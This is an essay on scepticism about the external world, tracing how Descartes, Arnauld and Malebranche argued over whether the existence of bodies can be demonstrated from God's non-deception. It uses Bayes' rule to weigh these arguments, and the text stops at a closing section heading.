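# Believing ordinary facts on probable evidence when a deceiver cannot be ruled out

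## The deceiver hypothesis and the kinds of certainty

Scepticism about the external world is the claim that nobody is justified in believing anything about things outside their own mind, such as tables, trees or other people. Its best-known support is the deceiver hypothesis, which supposes that some agent produces our evidence so that we believe what is false. Hardly anyone thinks the hypothesis is true. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, explains that philosophers now mostly treat scepticism as a paradox, in which plausible premises lead by valid steps to an absurd conclusion, and the task is to find which premise to give up. The choice is difficult because each premise expresses something that people ordinarily seem to accept about what a belief needs to be justified.

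In the 1680s, two French priests, Antoine Arnauld and Nicolas Malebranche, argued over whether anyone can prove that bodies exist. "Bodies" was their word for material things outside the mind. Both had learned much of their philosophy from René Descartes (1596–1650), and they were trying to answer a doubt he had raised.

### The doubt of the First Meditation

In *Meditations* (1641), Descartes wanted to rebuild his beliefs on foundations that could not be doubted. He resolved to withhold assent from anything not fully certain, as strictly as from what was plainly false. Examining his beliefs one by one would never end, so he attacked their sources, starting with the senses. They sometimes misled him about things that were small or far away, but he thought this gave him no reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter gown with a paper in his hand. Dreams gave him reason to doubt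 even that, because he had often dreamt he was sitting by the fire when he was undressed in bed, and he could find no sure sign that distinguished waking from sleep.

Newman (1994) points out in *Descartes on Unknown Faculties and Our Knowledge of the External World* that the doubts come in order of increasing strength. The doubt about dreaming has limits. A dreamer may be wrong about the fire, the gown and even having hands, but Descartes suggests that dreams must draw on something real, at the least on extension, shape, number and place. Painters, similarly, assemble satyrs from parts of real animals, and even a wholly new creature would need real colours. Descartes adds that two and three make five whether he is asleep or awake.

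To doubt these as well, Descartes needs a more powerful source of error. An all-powerful God could have made it so that there is no earth, no sky and no extended thing at all, while everything appears just as it does now. Such a God could even make him go wrong whenever he adds two and three. Some readers would rather deny that this God exists than doubt so much. Descartes answers that if he came about by fate or chance instead, the problem would be worse, because the less powerful his maker, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he always errs. He replaces God, whom he takes to be good, with "some evil spirit, supremely powerful and cunning" only at the end. He uses the spirit to keep the doubt in view when old habits of belief return.

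Doubting one body is different from doubting all bodies, though the two are easy to confuse. Doubt about one body is ordinary and can be settled by checking. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a visitor to a zoo may wonder whether the animal in the pen is a zebra or a disguised mule. The visitor can find out by asking the keeper or rubbing the stripes with a wet sponge. But the keeper and the sponge are bodies too, so someone who doubts all bodies at once has nothing left to check with. Even a proof that bodies of some sort exist would leave open whether there is a zebra in this pen, or a paper in Descartes's hand.

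Descartes also limits the purpose of his doubt, which concerns knowledge and not action. He concedes that the beliefs he is setting aside remain highly probable, so that it is "much more rational to believe than to deny them". Someone who thinks a justified belief requires only high probability would need no further argument that these beliefs are justified.

### The argument in steps

Recent writers tend to replace the evil spirit with a computer. In the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, Dr. Malgenius attaches a healthy human brain to his supercomputer and feeds the brain a complete illusory life. The reasoning is the same in both versions and runs as follows.

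1. If a deceiver produced all of a person's experiences, that person would have exactly the evidence that he or she has now.
2. So the person's evidence does not exclude a deceiver.
3. A belief about bodies is justified only if the evidence excludes a deceiver.
4. So the person is not justified in believing anything about bodies.

Quick versions of the argument go straight from the second line to the fourth. But as Echeverri insists, the possibility of a deceiver does not show that anyone lacks reasons for belief. The sceptic needs a principle connecting the two. Descartes uses his resolve to assent only to what is certain, which a reader can reasonably decline to adopt.

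Modern sceptical arguments therefore use principles that are harder to reject. According to the underdetermination principle, which Echeverri sets out, people have reasons to believe a claim only if their reasons favour it, on balance, over all the obvious alternatives. For example, someone who has no idea how zebras differ from crocodiles has no reason to believe that the animal ahead is a zebra. This principle requires much less than certainty, but it is still hard to see how experience could favour the existence of bodies over a deceiver who supplies the same experience. Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, work with a different principle, closure: if someone is justified in believing one thing, they are also justified in believing whatever it entails. Having hands entails not being a handless victim of an illusion, so anyone who cannot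 justifiably rule out the illusion cannot justifiably believe that they have hands. Closure applies at every degree of justification, from mere plausibility to certainty, so objecting that the sceptic demands too much justification does not answer the argument.

The four main answers object to the argument at different points. Descartes grants that the experiences would be the same and keeps the high standard, but he rejects step 2, the claim that nothing excludes a deceiver. His proof that bodies exist adds a premise that does not come from experience: a perfect God, the source of our faculties, would not deceive us (the non-deception principle). Arnauld defended a version of this premise against Malebranche.

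Malebranche accepts steps 1 and 2, and he accepts the standard in step 3 for anything that claims to be a demonstration. He does not end up a sceptic. In *Dialogue VI* of his *Dialogues on Metaphysics and on Religion*, he draws his proofs that bodies exist from revelation.

The defender of probable evidence rejects step 3 and holds that a belief can be justified on evidence that leaves room for error, a view now called fallibilism. This answers the argument as numbered above, but not yet the underdetermination version, which requires only that the evidence favour the existence of bodies over a deceiver. The defender's hardest task is to show that it does.

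Defenders of default trust also reject step 3, but for a different reason. They hold that we may believe appearances or testimony without first proving them reliable, unless we have reason for doubt. PhilPapers' *perception and skepticism* describes the "liberal" form of this view, on which the experience of seeing one's hands immediately justifies the belief that one has hands, and that belief then justifies the further belief that one is not a handless brain in a vat. The liberal therefore rules out the deceiver after forming ordinary beliefs, not before, as the sceptic requires.

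A few philosophers attack step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what the person knows, so someone who really sees a hand has more evidence than a victim who only seems to see one. Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, counts "there are no evil demons" among his own evidence, and points out that he would not have this evidence if a demon were deceiving him. This sounds like cheating, since the victim would claim the same thing just as confidently. Leite replies that a drunk man may be sure he is speaking clearly when he is slurring his words, but this mistake does not take away the evidence he has when sober. The comparison is a good one, and his reply works for someone who has no ground for suspicion. But Leite himself says that if there were some good reason in favour of the deceiver hypothesis,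 we could no longer use such evidence against it.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

People usually test a claim by looking for something they would observe if it were true but not if a rival claim were. Wiping a zebra with a wet sponge, for example, tests whether its stripes are painted, because paint would come off and natural stripes would stay. No observation can test the deceiver hypothesis this way, because the deceiver would make every experiment turn out as it would in a world of physical bodies. According to *Inferring and Explaining*, the deceiver, Malgenius, could also make his victim believe that a worthless argument against the hypothesis was sound.

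If every observation is equally expected with a deceiver and without one, then no observation counts against the deceiver hypothesis, but none supports it either. Any reason to favour one side must therefore come from something other than experience.

### Demonstration, moral certainty and probability

Much of the disagreement over step 3 is about what grade of certainty belief in bodies requires. The highest grade comes from demonstration, a proof whose conclusion follows necessarily from premises that nobody can doubt while thinking about them. For example, in a hall with 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, because the calendar has only 366 dates. We can know this without asking them, and nothing they said could overturn it.

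Moral certainty is assurance high enough to act on without hesitation, though error remains possible. "Moral" here refers to the conduct of life, not to right and wrong. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes gives the example of people who have never been to Rome but are sure that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so could have been lying. Mere probability is weaker and gives a reason to lean one way without being sure. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is reason enough to carry an umbrella, but a dry afternoon would not be surprising.

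Descartes considered the existence of bodies more certain than the existence of Rome is to people who have only heard of it. He counted the existence of material things, together with mathematical demonstrations, as absolutely certain on the ground that God is not a deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* quotes a letter of 1640 in which he distinguishes conviction from knowledge. Conviction leaves some reason that might lead us to doubt, whereas knowledge rests on a reason so strong that no stronger reason can ever shake it. By these definitions, people who have only heard of Rome have a very well-supported conviction that it exists, but not knowledge.

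The example of Rome depends on testimony, which is a report offered as true that its hearer takes as a source of belief. Arnauld had thought about testimony long before his dispute with Malebranche. In *Logic* (1662), he and Nicole separate truths about the unchanging natures of things, where a single exception refutes a general claim, from truths about events that might have gone otherwise. They argue that it would be absurd to believe in no event until someone proved that it had to happen, and just as absurd to believe in an event only because it is possible, since its opposite is possible too. Their rule is to weigh all the circumstances of the event and of the people who report it, and to ask how often such circumstances accompany falsehood.

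Arnauld and Nicole apply the rule to a dispute about where the emperor Constantine was baptised. One story, which rests on a single ancient writer known for fables, puts the baptism at Rome. Eusebius, a serious and learned historian who wrote soon after this very public event, contradicts that story. He could have lied, but Arnauld and Nicole believe him and think it reasonable to do so.

### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

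Probability theory makes this kind of weighing exact. Lopez introduces the terms in *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before we consider a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English, "likelihood" can mean the probability of the hypothesis itself, and confusing the two causes many mistakes.

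Bayes' rule connects the three. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it states that

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

To compare two rival hypotheses, write the rule out for each and divide one line by the other. The term P(E), which is often hard to estimate, cancels, and what remains is the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second.

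Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a disease, and that a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who do not. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 495 of the 9,900 who are well, so 90 of the 585 people who test positive are ill. A positive result is strong evidence, but the disease is rare enough that the patient probably does not have it.

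Now suppose the test came out positive for everybody, ill or well. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99 however often the doctor repeated it. The deceiver hypothesis is meant to make all experience equally uninformative about whether there is a deceiver, by supposing that we would have the same experiences either way.

When the likelihood ratio is 1, a belief can still be reasonable if its prior is strong. Arnauld and Nicole describe a contract signed by two notaries and ask whether it has been antedated, or given a false earlier date. They reckon that 999 such contracts in 1,000 are not antedated, and think this enough for belief when nothing else is known. Honest and antedated contracts both have the signatures, so the belief rests on how rare antedating is among contracts signed this way. Arnauld and Nicole would judge the contract false, however, if the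 man who supposedly lent 20,000 crowns turned out to have had less than 100 in cash at the time. In the odds form, that discovery must be more than 999 times as probable with an antedated contract as with an honest one to make antedating more likely than not. All of this assumes some record of how notaries' contracts have turned out, and nobody has such a record for worlds with and without a deceiver.

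## Descartes and Arnauld on a God who does not deceive

Descartes waits until the last of his six Meditations to give his final proof that bodies exist. By then he thinks he has proved that he exists as a thinking thing, that a perfect God made him, and that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. He had already tried to prove that bodies exist before establishing all of this. Vinci (2016), in *Body, Proof of the Existence of*, counts five linked attempts in the *Meditations* to prove that there is an external world. The failure of one of them explains much about the proof Descartes kept.

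In the Third Meditation Descartes notices that when he sits by a fire he feels the heat whether he wants to or not, which suggests that it comes from something other than himself. He decides that this proves nothing because, as Vinci explains, Descartes might have a capacity within him that produces sensations, as he apparently has when he dreams. He also feels a strong urge to believe that the heat comes from the fire, but he does not trust it, because such urges had often misled him when he was choosing between good and bad. In the Sixth Meditation he starts from the same two facts, the unwilled sensations and the urge to believe in bodies, but now thinks he can build a proof on them.

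### The proof in the Sixth Meditation

The proof runs as follows.

1. I have sensations that seem to be of bodies, and they come without my willing them, often against my will.
2. Something must cause them, and it can only be myself, God, some other spirit, or bodies.
3. I am not the cause.
4. I have a strong inclination to believe that the cause is bodies, and no faculty for discovering that this is wrong.
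5. If the cause were God or another spirit, God would therefore be a deceiver.
6. God is not a deceiver.
7. So the cause is bodies, and bodies exist.

The list of possible causes rests on a principle about ideas. Descartes holds that whatever an idea represents must have a cause that contains the same reality, either "formally" or "eminently". A real stone contains formally what the idea of a stone represents, because it is a stone. God contains it eminently, because his higher nature can produce a stone even though he is not one. Vinci notes that scholars disagree about whether "reality" here means a broad category, such as being a finite substance, or a specific property, such as being an intricate machine of a particular kind. On either reading, the principle does not exclude God, who contains eminently anything a body could contain. Descartes allows that a created spirit nobler than bodies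 might do so too.

Descartes needs a separate reason to rule himself out as the source of his sensations. In the Third Meditation he had not thought it enough that they come unbidden, so he now adds that the power producing them involves no act of understanding. He believes he has already shown that his nature consists only in thinking, so any power he has must be a power of thinking. A hidden mechanism that produced sensations without thought could not be part of him. Readers who suppose that much of the mind works outside our awareness will not grant this, and they can point to dreams, whose scenes the dreamer does not choose. Descartes would attribute dreams to the brain, but he can hardly appeal to the brain here because he has not yet proved that brains exist.

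The remaining candidates for the cause of our sensations are bodies, God and other spirits, and the sensations alone do not show which it is. To decide, Descartes relies on his natural inclination, a strong, untaught tendency to believe that sensations come from bodies. He knows he has this inclination by attending to his own mind. He still does not treat it as good evidence in itself, but he can rely on it now because God gave it to him and gave him no way to check it.

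Both halves of that premise are necessary. Suppose a carmaker fits a fuel gauge and seals the tank, so that the driver cannot check the fuel level any other way. If the gauge is wrong, the driver has a complaint against the maker. His complaint would be much weaker if he could have opened the tank and looked, and he would have none if there were no gauge and he had guessed.

The evil spirit of the First Meditation is one of the "other spirits" on the list, and Descartes finally rules it out here. God would be at fault even if he did not send the false sensations himself. Falkenstein, in *Descartes, Meditations VIb*, explains that a God who is no deceiver would not let another spirit deceive us either, unless he gave us some means of detecting the error.

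### Why a perfect being would not deceive

In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes concedes that the ability to deceive can look like a sign of cleverness or power, but he says the will to deceive comes from malice or weakness, which a perfect being lacks. His argument fits the usual reasons for lying. People lie to get something they could not get honestly, or because they fear what will happen if they tell the truth, and an all-powerful being is never in either position. The argument fits less well with kindly lies, such as a doctor's to a patient, which the friar Marin Mersenne raised as an objection.

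In his reply to Mersenne, Descartes gives another reason why God does not deceive, which does not mention motives. God is the supreme being, so he must also be supremely good and true, and it would be a contradiction for anything he created to tend positively towards falsehood. Descartes's proof that bodies exist needs something like this. If there were no bodies, God would not have told anyone that there were. He would have given people sensations and an inclination to believe in bodies, and they would have drawn the false conclusion themselves. Someone who thinks that deceiving requires saying something false could then reply that God had deceived nobody. That reply fails on the reasoning Descartes gives Mersenne, because a faculty that misled people even when they used it properly would tend positively towards falsehood, whatever its maker had said.

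The non-deception principle cannot mean that people never make mistakes, since they do. In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes notes that God could have made him unable to err and always wills what is best, and he asks whether it is therefore better to err than not to. He answers that he should not be surprised if he cannot understand God's reasons. He also argues that his errors are his own doing, because his will reaches further than his understanding and he goes wrong when he judges things he does not clearly understand. He could have withheld judgement, so he cannot blame God. God guarantees only that the proper use of the faculties he gave people will not lead them into error.

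### Which beliefs the principle covers

This reasoning applies to other instinctive beliefs as well as the belief in bodies. Falkenstein points out that if God would be a deceiver for giving us one false instinctive belief and no means of correcting it, he would be a deceiver for giving us any other. Descartes himself draws the general rule that there can be no falsity in his opinions unless God has also given him some faculty for correcting it. So we may accept an instinctive belief when nothing else in our faculties contradicts it.

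Many ordinary beliefs about bodies fail this rule. A tower that looks round from a distance may turn out to be square, and the sun looks about a foot across, though astronomers calculate that it is far larger. Lukewarm water feels hot to chilled fingers and cool to fingers that have just held a hot cup. We have discovered each of these mistakes, so God did give us the means to correct them, and Descartes attributes the belief that things are exactly as they look to hasty judgement rather than natural instinct. The rule still supports the beliefs that bodies exist, that they are extended and located somewhere in space, and that they have some shape, size and motion, even if not exactly the ones we perceive. Their actual shapes obey the laws of geometry.

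Falkenstein then asks why the argument should not also prove that bodies have some colour or temperature, even if not the ones they appear to have. We seem as strongly inclined to think that grass is really green as that it takes up space. He finds Descartes's best answer in *Principles of Philosophy*. Some bodies are transparent and so have no colour, and others have no smell or taste, so we learn from experience that a body can lack any of these qualities, but we never meet a body that lacks extension. Differences in colour must still come from some difference in the bodies, since God would not have given us the sensations for no purpose, but that difference need not resemble what we see.

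Descartes also applies the rule to his own body. One of the bodies he seems to perceive has limbs he can move at will. He sees everything else from its position, and he feels its injuries as pain instead of merely observing them the way a sailor observes damage to his ship. He is strongly inclined to believe that this body is his, and he has nothing that shows the belief to be false, so he concludes that it is true.

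Descartes leaves a difficulty unresolved. In the Fourth Meditation he argues that God is not to blame for ordinary mistakes because people could have withheld judgement. But people can apparently withhold judgement about bodies too, as Descartes himself has done since the First Meditation. If that ability excuses God when someone misjudges the shape of a tower, it seems to excuse him equally when people believe in bodies that do not exist. Descartes's proof that bodies exist therefore works only if God would also owe us a way to discover that this belief was false. Malebranche's reply to the proof starts from this gap.

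### Arnauld's version

While still in his twenties, Arnauld wrote the fourth set of objections that Descartes printed with the *Meditations*. He complained that Descartes's use of God to guarantee clear and distinct perception looked circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld*, he also asked Descartes to say that he was only pretending not to know who had made him, and Descartes inserted words to that effect in the Sixth Meditation. Twenty years later, in the *Logic*, Arnauld and Nicole mention people who think the existence of everything external is uncertain, but only as a supposition, "if there were people able to doubt" such things. According to the encyclopedia, this is as near as Arnauld comes to Descartes's method of doubt, and nothing in it suggests that he thought anyone could really doubt the external world.

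If he was right about that, he can answer the difficulty about withholding judgement, because nobody can blame a person for keeping a belief that he has no power to give up. Descartes, in his months of doubt, would then have been setting beliefs aside only for the sake of argument, and his doubt would not show that God had left him any real way to avoid the error.

Arnauld returned to the proof in *On True and False Ideas* (1683), the book that opened his public dispute with Malebranche. Most of the book concerns perception. Malebranche held that when we look at the sun, our minds directly perceive an idea of it in God. Arnauld replied that we perceive the sun itself, and that nothing comes between our perceptions and their objects.

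Arnauld accepts that people can have perceptions when nothing outside the mind corresponds to them, according to Schulthess (1986) in *Antoine Arnauld et Thomas Reid, défenseurs des certitudes perceptives communes*. In such cases they are conceiving of a merely possible object. So Arnauld does not use this view to argue that the sun must exist because we perceive the sun itself. He makes the same concession in an axiom translated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld*, where he writes that it is very certain that I conceive of bodies when I think I do, though it may not be certain that those bodies exist or are as I conceive them. He therefore needs a separate argument that bodies exist, and like Descartes he bases it on God.

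He sets out his principles like a geometry book, with definitions, axioms and postulates. The postulates are claims he asks the reader to grant. Schulthess quotes the fifth, that the bodies I think I see are ordinarily real bodies existing outside me. The word "ordinarily" allows for mistakes about particular things, so the postulate can be true even if a traveller takes a mirage for a lake or a zoo visitor takes a painted mule for a zebra.

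In a further axiom, Arnauld writes that he is certain that he has a body and that the earth, the sun, the moon and many other bodies exist outside his mind. He is certain of this "by reason, assuming that God is not a deceiver, or at least by faith". The mention of faith makes the axiom easy for Malebranche to accept because, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vision in God*, he thought that certainty about what exists requires both faith and the senses. Arnauld still has to show that reason can provide this certainty without faith, and he takes this up in chapter 28, near the end of the book.

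The axiom also goes beyond Descartes's proof in the Sixth Meditation, which concludes only that bodies of some kind exist. Arnauld names the earth, the sun and the moon, and he can do so only if God's guarantee also covers the belief that we ordinarily see the bodies we seem to see.

### The argument from conversation

Schulthess describes chapter 28 as a series of arguments close to common sense. In Schulthess's account, Arnauld's first argument is that I know I can make other people understand me through speech, but if there were no external world, God would be deceiving me whenever I had a conversation and believed I was really talking to someone. Since God is not a deceiver, there is an external world. Schulthess adds that Arnauld thinks God's truthfulness, as Descartes had demonstrated it, is enough by itself to defeat Malebranche's position.

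The reasoning has the same form as Descartes's, but the example of conversation makes the charge of deceit much easier to support. If God produced the warmth and flicker of a fire, he would at most have let Arnauld conclude that there was a fire, and someone might doubt that a sensation can deceive anybody, because it asserts nothing. That doubt does not extend to the false reports God would be making if he supplied a friend's half of a conversation. He would be answering Arnauld's questions, telling him news and perhaps making promises in the name of a friend who did not exist, which is very like ordinary lying.

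Conversation, however, is better evidence for other people than for bodies. Two minds could in principle converse without mouths or ears if God or some spirit carried their thoughts from one to the other. Arnauld would then have a real friend to talk to and would be mistaken only in thinking that his friend had a body. To get from other people to bodies, Arnauld needs God to guarantee a further belief, that other people speak to us by means of bodies. That belief rests on the same natural inclination that Descartes relied on.

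### If God causes the sensations himself

Arnauld could not adopt Descartes's proof unchanged, because he had come to disagree with him about where sensations come from. In his *Examen* (1680), a defence of Descartes's philosophy against a critic named Le Moine, Arnauld allows three explanations of why a person sees when light strikes the eye. The motion in the eye might cause the perception, the soul might produce it in itself, or God might give it to the soul.

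Arnauld rejects the eye as a cause of perception because a moving body can at most move another body, and a soul cannot be pushed. He rejects the soul because it is not aware of the motions in the eye and so could not produce the right perception each time, let alone so promptly. He concludes that God causes the perceptions, having undertaken to produce certain ones whenever certain motions occur in the sense organs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that A. R. Ndiaye still reads Arnauld as believing that mind and body act on each other, but it finds Steven Nadler's case for the other reading convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Arnauld explicitly denies that a person's body acts on the mind.

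Arnauld's view that God produces our sensations directly comes close to what Descartes said would make God a deceiver. Descartes says in the Sixth Meditation that people are inclined to believe that bodies produce their sensations, and this belief is false if God produces them directly. Yet Arnauld also insists that God is no deceiver.

Descartes's own rule about correctable errors offers a solution. Arnauld thinks that reason can show anyone that a body cannot act on a soul. If so, God has given us the means to correct the belief that bodies produce our sensations, and has not deceived us. No similar reasoning shows that bodies do not exist, so God still guarantees our belief that they do. This would fit Arnauld's general account of mistakes about the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a sensation such as pain is perfectly clear as long as we take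 it for a state of the mind. We become confused when we judge that something exactly like the pain is in the hand, a habit we picked up in childhood and for which God is not responsible.

With this way out, Arnauld loses Descartes's argument by elimination, which ruled out other causes of our sensations until only bodies remained. If God causes the sensations whether or not there are bodies, their cause no longer helps to decide whether bodies exist. The case for bodies then depends entirely on our natural inclination to believe in them and on God's truthfulness. This also brings Arnauld very near to Malebranche, who likewise held that God causes all our sensations. Their remaining disagreement is almost entirely about whether God would be deceiving us if there were no bodies.

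### Why Arnauld counts the result as a demonstration

*On an Argument for the Existence of Bodies* (2004) sets out the reasonable case for believing in bodies that remains when God is removed from the argument. Bodies are possible, nothing proves that there are none, and we are strongly inclined to believe in them, so we have more reason to believe than to disbelieve. We should therefore follow our natural judgement as long as reason cannot correct it. A careful person could accept every step and still think that the conclusion might be false.

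With God in the argument, the natural judgement that bodies exist is more than probable. If God made us so that we believe something and cannot correct the belief, and God is not a deceiver, then the belief is true. Arnauld holds that God would be a deceiver if there were no bodies. He takes Descartes to have demonstrated that God is not a deceiver, and he can know by attending to his own mind that he is inclined to believe in bodies. The existence of bodies follows necessarily from these premises, as a demonstration requires.

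This argument can be a demonstration even though the existence of bodies is not a necessary truth, since God could have made a world without them. The necessity that a demonstration requires is in the step from premises to conclusion. "I am thinking, so I exist" is as certain as any proof in geometry, although the person who says it might never have been born. Malebranche held the stricter view that only necessary truths can be demonstrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Arnauld turned this rule against him. One of Malebranche's own maxims was that God acts by general laws and not by separate decisions for each event, but he admitted that miracles are exceptions. A maxim with exceptions is not a necessary truth, so by his own rule Malebranche could not demonstrate it. This objection shows that Malebranche's position was inconsistent, but not that his rule is wrong.

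Arnauld was also unlikely to give up a proof because of awkward cases. Another axiom in *On True and False Ideas* is that no difficulty people raise should make us doubt what we know with entire certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the *Logic*. Arnauld and Nicole find it inconceivable that a grain of wheat has as many parts as the whole world, but they accept it because they think the infinite divisibility of matter has been demonstrated. The axiom is sensible for someone who already has a demonstration, but it does not help decide whether an argument is one, and Malebranche denied that Arnauld's was.

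The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters, although neither Descartes nor Arnauld reasoned with numbers. The evidence is that people have the natural inclination and no way to correct it. Suppose for simplicity that this is certain if bodies exist. If a perfect God would never leave people in that condition when there were no bodies, the evidence has zero probability in a world without bodies. The evidence then rules out such a world, however probable it seemed beforehand.

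Suppose someone grants that God exists and is good, but allows 1 chance in 100 that he would leave people believing in bodies even if there were none, for some good reason that they cannot see. The likelihood ratio is 100. If the prior odds were even, the posterior probability that bodies exist is 100 in 101, or about 99 per cent. If the prior odds were 1 to 99 against bodies, the posterior odds are 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50 per cent. So if there is even a slight chance that a good God would leave us mistaken about bodies, Arnauld's argument is only probable, and how probable it makes the existence of bodies depends on the prior odds.

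## Malebranche on why the existence of bodies cannot be demonstrated

Malebranche believed as firmly as Arnauld did that bodies exist, and he thought Descartes had given the strongest proofs of this that reason alone can supply. He denied only that any of these proofs is a demonstration. He first explained why in 1678, in the sixth of the Elucidations appended to his main work, translated into English as *Malebranch's Search after Truth* (1695). He returned to the subject in the sixth of his *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion* (1688), where a pupil named Aristes asks for a rigorous demonstration that bodies exist. His teacher Theodore, who speaks for Malebranche, answers that he has none and thinks he can demonstrate that nobody could give one.

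### Why looking is not enough

In the Elucidation, Malebranche argues that the senses do not settle whether bodies exist, though most people would say they need only look, and touch if they suspect a trick. The senses also make us place light in the sun, heat in the fire and sweetness in sugar, although he thinks these qualities exist only in the soul that feels them. If the senses are wrong about where the heat is, he sees little reason to rely on them when we judge that there is a fire.

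People who have lost an arm often go on feeling violent pain in it, even though pain seems to be the best evidence anyone has of a body. They know the arm is gone because they remember losing it and can look. Malebranche says that a man who had forgotten the loss, and had no sense left except the one by which he feels the pain, could never persuade himself that he had no arm.

Malebranche also mentions madmen who believe that they are made of glass or have the body of a cockerel. They do feel that way, and their only mistake is to judge that their bodies are as they feel. A sane person who judges his body solely by how it feels is using the same method, and Malebranche attributes his success to "good Fortune". Comparing our perceptions with other people's does not settle the matter either. If a peasant had eyes like telescopes and described the mountains on the moon, his companions would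 call him mad because they could not see them.

These cases show that the senses sometimes mislead us, which Descartes had accepted. Malebranche also has a reason to think that nobody ever observes a body, because he held that we directly perceive only ideas in God, which would make matter itself invisible. In the first Dialogue, Theodore supposes that God destroys everything except the two speakers and then presents the same ideas to their minds as before. They would still see the study, the desk and the chairs. A man who had never left China could see them too, if the right movements occurred in his brain.

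According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Malebranche, Nicolas (1638–1715)* (1998), Arnauld objected that this theory surrounds the mind with a "palace of ideas" and leaves it no access to anything beyond. Malebranche agrees that we do not see bodies directly. We could therefore know that they exist only by inferring it from something else we know, or by learning it from someone who can tell us.

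### The argument from free creation

In section 5 of the sixth Dialogue, Malebranche has Theodore argue that we cannot infer from God that bodies exist. God is the obvious starting point for such an inference, since bodies could exist only if he made them.

1. To demonstrate a truth, we must show that the ideas it joins contain a necessary relation to each other.
2. The idea of God is the idea of an infinitely perfect being, who needs nothing beyond himself.
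3. That idea contains no necessary relation to any created thing.
4. If bodies exist, it is because God freely chose to create them.
5. So nobody can demonstrate from the idea of God that bodies exist.

Theodore points out that a weaker claim would do at step 3. He needs only that we do not see any necessity for matter to come from God, because a demonstration has to show the necessity. He also allows that reason can discover some of God's decisions, such as the decision to reward good actions and punish crimes, because they follow from God's perfection. The decision to create matter is not one of these. If anything, God's self-sufficiency seems to count against it, because a being who lacks nothing has no need of a world.

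An architect's drawings are a fair comparison. We can calculate a house's floor area exactly from the drawings, but we cannot tell from them whether anyone built it. Knowing that the architect was perfectly honest would not help. We would have to visit the site or ask him. If Malebranche is right that matter is invisible, we cannot check for bodies by looking, so we can only ask their creator.

In the Elucidation, Malebranche applies the point even to the saints in heaven, who see God more clearly than anyone on earth. They see evidently that the Father begets the Son, because in Christian doctrine this is necessary, but they do not see the existence of a material world in the same way. They are certain of it only because God makes his will known to them.

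This is a good argument against anyone who tries to derive the existence of bodies from God's nature alone, but Descartes and Arnauld did not try to. Their proof also relies on the fact that we are inclined to believe in bodies and cannot correct the belief. They need a necessary relation between the existence of bodies and this fact combined with God's truthfulness. Section 5 does not rule out such a relation.

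Malebranche can hardly object that we might not have had this inclination to believe in bodies. He treats the existence of his own mind as fully evident, though God was as free not to create it as not to create matter. He knows his mind by being conscious of it, and he is conscious of the inclination in the same way. To answer Descartes and Arnauld, he has to show that the inclination proves less than they think.

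### Assent that we can withhold

In the Elucidation, Malebranche grants Descartes that our natural inclination makes it reasonable to believe in bodies. If that inclination misled us and we could not correct it, God would seem "in some measure" to be the author of our errors. Malebranche concludes that we ought to believe in bodies and calls the argument "pretty just", but he denies that it is a demonstration, because God does not force us to accept it.

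This denial depends on a rule about assent, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* explains. Malebranche holds that everything the mind takes in has some appearance of truth, so a mind that had to accept whatever appeared true would almost always be deceived. God gave us freedom so that we could refuse assent to what is merely probable and keep investigating. We should withhold assent until we perceive something so clearly that we cannot doubt it without feeling what he calls the inward reproaches of our reason, as we would if we tried to doubt that twice two is four. Malebranche calls this compelling clarity "evidence", so a belief can have a great deal in its favour and still lack evidence in his sense.

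Malebranche holds that we are inclined, but not compelled, to believe in bodies. The inclination, he writes, "only inclines us to it by Impression". If we let ourselves be absolutely convinced, then "'tis we who act, and not God in us", and a free act of ours can be mistaken. Malebranche thus takes Descartes's defence of God over everyday errors and extends it to the belief in bodies. He thinks this is justified because the same sort of inclination leads us to believe, wrongly, that snow is white and fire is hot. It also misleads us about size, shape and motion, so he asks how anyone can be certain that it does not mislead us about existence.

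Malebranche admits that reason can correct the belief that there is heat in the fire much more easily than the belief that there is a fire. Descartes's whole proof depended on this difference. Malebranche counts it as evidence that bodies exist, but we can fail to find a mistake in a belief without seeing that it is true.

Arnauld could reply that nobody has this freedom to withhold assent, and Malebranche later came close to agreeing. Near the end of section 8 of the sixth Dialogue, Theodore says he does not believe that anyone can seriously doubt that bodies exist. If nobody can, our assent to their existence does not look free, and Malebranche seems to lose his reason for denying that the argument is a demonstration.

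Malebranche can answer that people may be unable to give up a belief for reasons unrelated to seeing its truth. A man terrified of heights may be unable to stop believing that the glass floor under him will give way, and this is no sign that it will. Instinct could fix the belief in bodies in the same way. But if Malebranche answers this way, he can no longer use our freedom to withhold assent to prove that the belief lacks evidence. He needs another reason for thinking that our inclination to believe in bodies does not show us the truth.

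### An inclination made for survival

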